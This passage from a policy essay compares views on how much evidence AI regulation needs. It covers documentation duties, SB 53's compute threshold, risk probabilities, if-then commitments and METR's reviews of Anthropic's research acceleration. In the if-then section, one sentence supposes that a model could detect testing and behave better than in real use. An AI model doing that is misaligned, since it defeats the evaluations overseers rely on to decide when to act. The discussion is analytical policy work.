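Casper and colleagues expect documentation requirements to change how companies behave. In an American lawsuit, each side can obtain relevant documents from the other, so a company that records a danger may be creating evidence for whoever later sues it. The critics quote legal advice that warns businesses about this, with the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible fault. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case in which internal communications about risk helped to defeat a company. A cautious firm therefore has a reason to write nothing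 down. If the law requires the documents, it no longer has that choice, and a developer with weak precautions has to explain why its rivals did better. The critics call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D effect.

The mechanism is plausible, but companies could respond by having lawyers remove anything informative from the documents. Comparison in court is the critics' main safeguard against this, and no government in their survey had adopted it. The survey covered six countries and the European Union as of February 2025. The EU fully met nine of the fifteen objectives and partly met five. Brazil, China and South Korea fully met three each, while Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States met only one each, by having a government AI institute. Governments get credit in the table for having a rule, regardless of how well it works,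 and the American entry predates the state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

One of the two objections Casper and colleagues answer is that the objectives would burden developers. They reply that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but a weaker one for a small company with no compliance staff. The existing commitments also raise the question of what a law would add. Hiscott answers that big technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before.

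The other objection is that reporting duties could lead to overreach, because the information might be used to justify stricter rules. The critics reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They add that it would be "very precarious" to protect a democratic society from information about what it consumes. This reply will not reassure anyone who doubts that legislators will read the evidence sensibly, but that doubt applies to evidence-based policy in general.

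### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Casper and colleagues called the 2024 statement's four milestones "extremely easy to agree with" and "unworkably vague". For example, a public database of AI risks already existed, but it was unclear whether it completed the first milestone, a taxonomy of risks. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, was less critical of the fourth milestone, a blueprint that pairs conditions with responses. It compared the blueprint to if-then commitments, which are advance agreements that a stated finding will trigger a stated response, but said that people serious about evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers.

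In the Science paper, Bommasani and his co-authors dropped the milestones and made six recommendations to policymakers. Their advice on disclosure and testing is far more specific than anything in the statement. But they reduced the blueprint to a few sentences on if-then protocols, still without a trigger, and left the relationship between evidence and action to future work.

The critics had also complained that the statement favoured a registry, testing and incident reports without giving regulators any particular role in them. The Science paper partly answers this complaint by recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It recommends only incentives for testing before release, whereas the critics would allow governments to compel an independent assessment. The Science paper goes further than the Pitfalls paper on legal protection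 for outside researchers. It calls for a safe harbour against liability, while the Pitfalls paper would only have developers document whether they offer one.

The Science paper omits the sentence that drew the most criticism, in which Bommasani and colleagues asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before any "highly committal policy". Its authors do not say that they have changed their minds. They now write that policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is limited, but someone who wanted proof of catastrophic risk before any ban could agree with that. It is therefore as unclear as it was in 2024 how much evidence a substantive rule needs.

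The last criticism, from Casper and colleagues, was that the statement did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the statement gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the authors or the affiliations. The critics were right to find this inadequate, although the omission does not make the statement's argument wrong.

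The Science paper has a proper disclosure, which names the companies of Li, Stoica and Liang and adds ties that the critics had not counted, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Dawn Song's company, Oasis Labs. It also cites the Pitfalls paper in a passage about how people have misused evidence-based policy. But it never discusses the distinction between process and substantive regulation, even though most of its recommendations are process regulation. It also says little about bias within the research community, beyond valuing outside research for its independence from commercial incentives.

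The critics have not updated their case. Their September 2025 revision still responds to the 2024 statement and does not list the Science paper among its references.

### Compute thresholds

The disagreement over compute thresholds has become more pressing since both papers appeared. Casper and colleagues concede that training computation can be a poor proxy for danger, and that rules restricting model releases would need careful cost-benefit analysis. They defend thresholds mainly for process rules, at least until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. If a threshold only determines who must register, the worst outcome they foresee is that some companies will do more paperwork than regulators intended.

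Bommasani and colleagues objected to such thresholds more strongly in a 2024 paper than in the Science paper, which advises governments to avoid "absolute reliance" on computation or cost. Both papers cite the researcher Sara Hooker's critique of thresholds, so they do not differ much on the facts.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than this. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum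 LessWrong, Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training, so it is directly comparable with the legal threshold.

A model below the compute threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so its release does not trigger the law's duty to publish risk assessments. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic itself may still be covered, since its largest models could exceed 10^26. Even so, missing such a model leaves the government without the evidence that the rule was supposed to produce. The critics considered the opposite mistake, catching too many models, which does little harm. Newsom's complaint in 2024 that a threshold would miss smaller but equally dangerous models now looks better founded.

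By the critics' own reasoning, the remedy is to lower the threshold, because a little unnecessary paperwork matters less than missing a capable model. Anthropic has also reached this conclusion, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect the company more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Its support for such a change is hard to reconcile with the tobacco comparison.

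A lower number would eventually become outdated too, though. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

Kaplan focused on another possible yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over training compute because it measures something the model has learned. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems,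 so a limit based on loss alone would miss improvements from that stage.

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute test and its revenue test, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, so the revenue test cannot bring in a model that the compute test has missed. The California Legislature expected gaps, and said in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that new legislation might be needed for models from smaller companies or models "behind the frontier". But some of the Claude models that fall below the compute threshold were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

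## How much evidence binding rules should need

Both sides of the dispute support duties to test, document and report, but they disagree about when a government may impose costly limits, such as a ban on releasing a model, to prevent a harm that nobody has yet seen. Supporters of such limits have to rely on predictions, so the disagreement is partly about whether a prediction counts as evidence.

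### Probabilities of catastrophe

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often put a number on the risk, such as 10% over a few decades. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these numbers are guesses and that governments should not base policy on them.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids, even though nobody has seen a catastrophic strike, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore depend on personal judgement, and they vary widely.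 In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting specialist estimated 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ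 only on the rare events, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the first rule, which is still more than any human forecaster has on record.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts that people can check within a few years, such as those of AI's economic effects. For catastrophic risk, they want policies that help even if the danger turns out to be negligible. Their examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, are transparency requirements, incident reporting, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one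 model could affect every product built on it.

*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) doesn't rule out precaution altogether. It says a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. By this standard, voluntary commitments to test models before release need relatively little justification. But the paper doesn't explain how strong the justification for a severe measure must be, which leaves much the same gap as the 2024 statement's "high evidentiary standard".

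A reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make things worse. The reader added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but somebody who thinks the danger is grave could just as reasonably put the burden on the companies creating it.

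### Prediction in the California report

Bommasani and Scott Singer took a broader view of evidence as lead writers of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. They and their colleagues count historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. In the section "Evidence-Based Policymaking Beyond Observed Harms", they point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

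The example shows that prediction can be good evidence, but physicists had a tested theory of what a bomb would do. ExxonMobil's researchers, who the report says modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, also had a tested theory to work from. Both cases are more like Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example than like AI.

The report's history of the internet is a better parallel. The network's early designers built it for a small, trusted community, although researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. This history is a reason to think about safety early, although legislators can't use it to estimate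 the probability of an AI disaster.

Some past precautions have also failed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US government restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, and later had to back down. Encryption then made online banking and shopping possible. Anyone who uses historical comparisons as evidence has to include cases like this, but the California report's three main case studies all concern dangers that people addressed too late.

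Even so, Bommasani and colleagues require noticeably less evidence than the 2024 statement. They write that well-designed governance can do good when it matches "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms". That phrase could cover a great deal, including loss of control, which many people have hypothesised. In practice, the report uses predictions mainly to support transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. Narayanan was one of the draft's reviewers.

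The working group took no position on any bill. SB 53, which became law three months later, matches much of the group's advice but omits the recommended safe harbour for outside evaluators. Both the report and the law leave open whether a prediction could justify a ban.

### What waiting costs

A simple model can show what the disagreement is about. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

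Suppose that acting now costs C and certainly prevents the harm. The risk is real with probability p. If the government waits, reliable evidence of a real risk arrives in time with probability q, and the government then acts at the same cost, C. If the evidence doesn't arrive in time, society suffers the harm, H. If the risk isn't real, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

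p[qC + (1 − q)H]

Let C be 1, H be 100 and p be 0.02. If q is 0.5, waiting costs 0.02 × (0.5 + 50) = 1.01, slightly more than the cost of 1 for acting now. If a reporting rule raises q to 0.9, waiting costs only 0.02 × (0.9 + 10) = 0.218. The government can then wait instead of acting now, so the rule is worth up to 1 − 0.218 = 0.782, minus the cost of the rule itself. A rule that leaves q at 0.5 doesn't provide this benefit, even if it produces a lot of paperwork.

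The result changes a great deal with other values of p and H:

| Chance that the risk is real (p) | Harm (H) | Cost of waiting, q = 0.5 | Cost of waiting, q = 0.9 | Most the rule is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.218 | 0.782 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10.1 | 2.18 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 100.01 | 20.018 | 0 |

Someone who puts p at 0.1% would wait anyway, so the rule is worth little to them and even modest compliance costs could outweigh it. Someone who puts p at 20% would act now with or without the rule. The rule matters most to people whose estimates fall between these. At q = 0.5, acting now is the better choice once p exceeds about 2%, while at q = 0.9 the threshold is about 9%. Better evidence-gathering therefore allows people with different estimates of the risk to agree to wait.

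Narayanan and Kapoor would object to p, because they think nobody can estimate it. They also warn against calculations in which H is so large that it outweighs everything else, as in the last row. But a government that waits without choosing numbers is still acting as though p and H were small enough to make waiting worthwhile.

People disagree about C as well. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of documentation small and accept that a ban needs much more careful justification. Narayanan and Kapoor include the loss of freedom and competition in the cost of restrictions. They would rather reduce H through resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals secure their computers. If such measures halved H to 50, the cost of waiting at q = 0.5 would fall from 1.01 to 0.51. Casper and colleagues think q is low because companies control so much of the evidence,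 and the Science paper's recommendations are mostly attempts to raise it.

The model leaves out several important factors. Restrictions may fail or even increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to do. Acting late may cost more than acting early, and may be impossible if anyone can already download the AI model. Evidence can be wrong, in which case a government bears the cost C without any benefit. A reporting rule can also be useful without raising q if, as Casper and colleagues predict, companies become more careful once they have to write down what they know.

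### If-then commitments

If-then commitments, which the Science paper endorses in its closing lines, avoid the argument over p. The paper notes that governments already use such protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a concrete trigger for safeguards, which Shakeel Hashim quoted in Transformer in 2024. The safeguards would apply once a model could "serve as a virtual substitute for an expert adviser" on producing biological and chemical weapons. A company could then deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and it would have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

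Hashim considers this approach evidence-based because no restriction applies until a test result justifies it. Until then, companies only have to write a plan and test their models regularly, so they lose little if the danger never appears.

The trigger still needs a standard of evidence. A company can promise to act when tests show that a model is dangerous, or when tests can no longer show that it is safe. In a doubtful case, the two standards lead to opposite decisions. Bommasani and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the company could have released the model without them.

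Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and at present this is usually the company that developed it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and helped develop if-then commitments, has examined how Anthropic judges the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk.

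The next report, in August, led to a narrower disagreement. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Somebody other than the company should probably make the measurement if the difference between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether the company has to act.

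Even an independent judge is limited by the quality of the tests. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, the trigger could fail in the cases that matter most.

The last difficulty, Hashim worried, is that if politicians wait until a model crosses a line and legislation then takes another 24 months, the rules may come too late. Legislators could pass the restriction in advance and have it take effect automatically when a model crosses the line. But Hashim thought it was too early to write particular triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. He preferred to require companies to write their own commitments and keep them. SB 53 takes roughly this approach, which avoids the delay but lets each company set its own trigger.

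### Whether evidence is arriving in time

Some evidence arrived quickly after Newsom's veto in September 2024. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their draft that March. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. The hacking incidents at OpenAI and other companies followed a year later.

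Much of the 2025 evidence came from documents that the companies chose to publish. It also showed what models could do in tests, which is weaker evidence of whether a real attacker would succeed. A government that required strong evidence could still have found it insufficient.

The latest evidence about AI research shows that a clear answer can be hard to get even with unusual access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between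 March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. An official could cite the 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to justify waiting, or the 2.9 to justify acting.

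If the central estimate is right, Hashim's concern about slow legislation has become more serious. During two years of lawmaking, Anthropic's models would advance about as much as they would have in four years at the earlier rate.

People also draw very different conclusions from the same finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful because their own tests of open-ended research produced poor results. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict them.

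Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. It added that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

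METR disclosed most of what the Science paper recommends that evaluators disclose, so readers can judge how far to trust it, but they can't judge the evidence for themselves. Casper and colleagues propose giving authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. That would fit this case better, because officials could examine the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.
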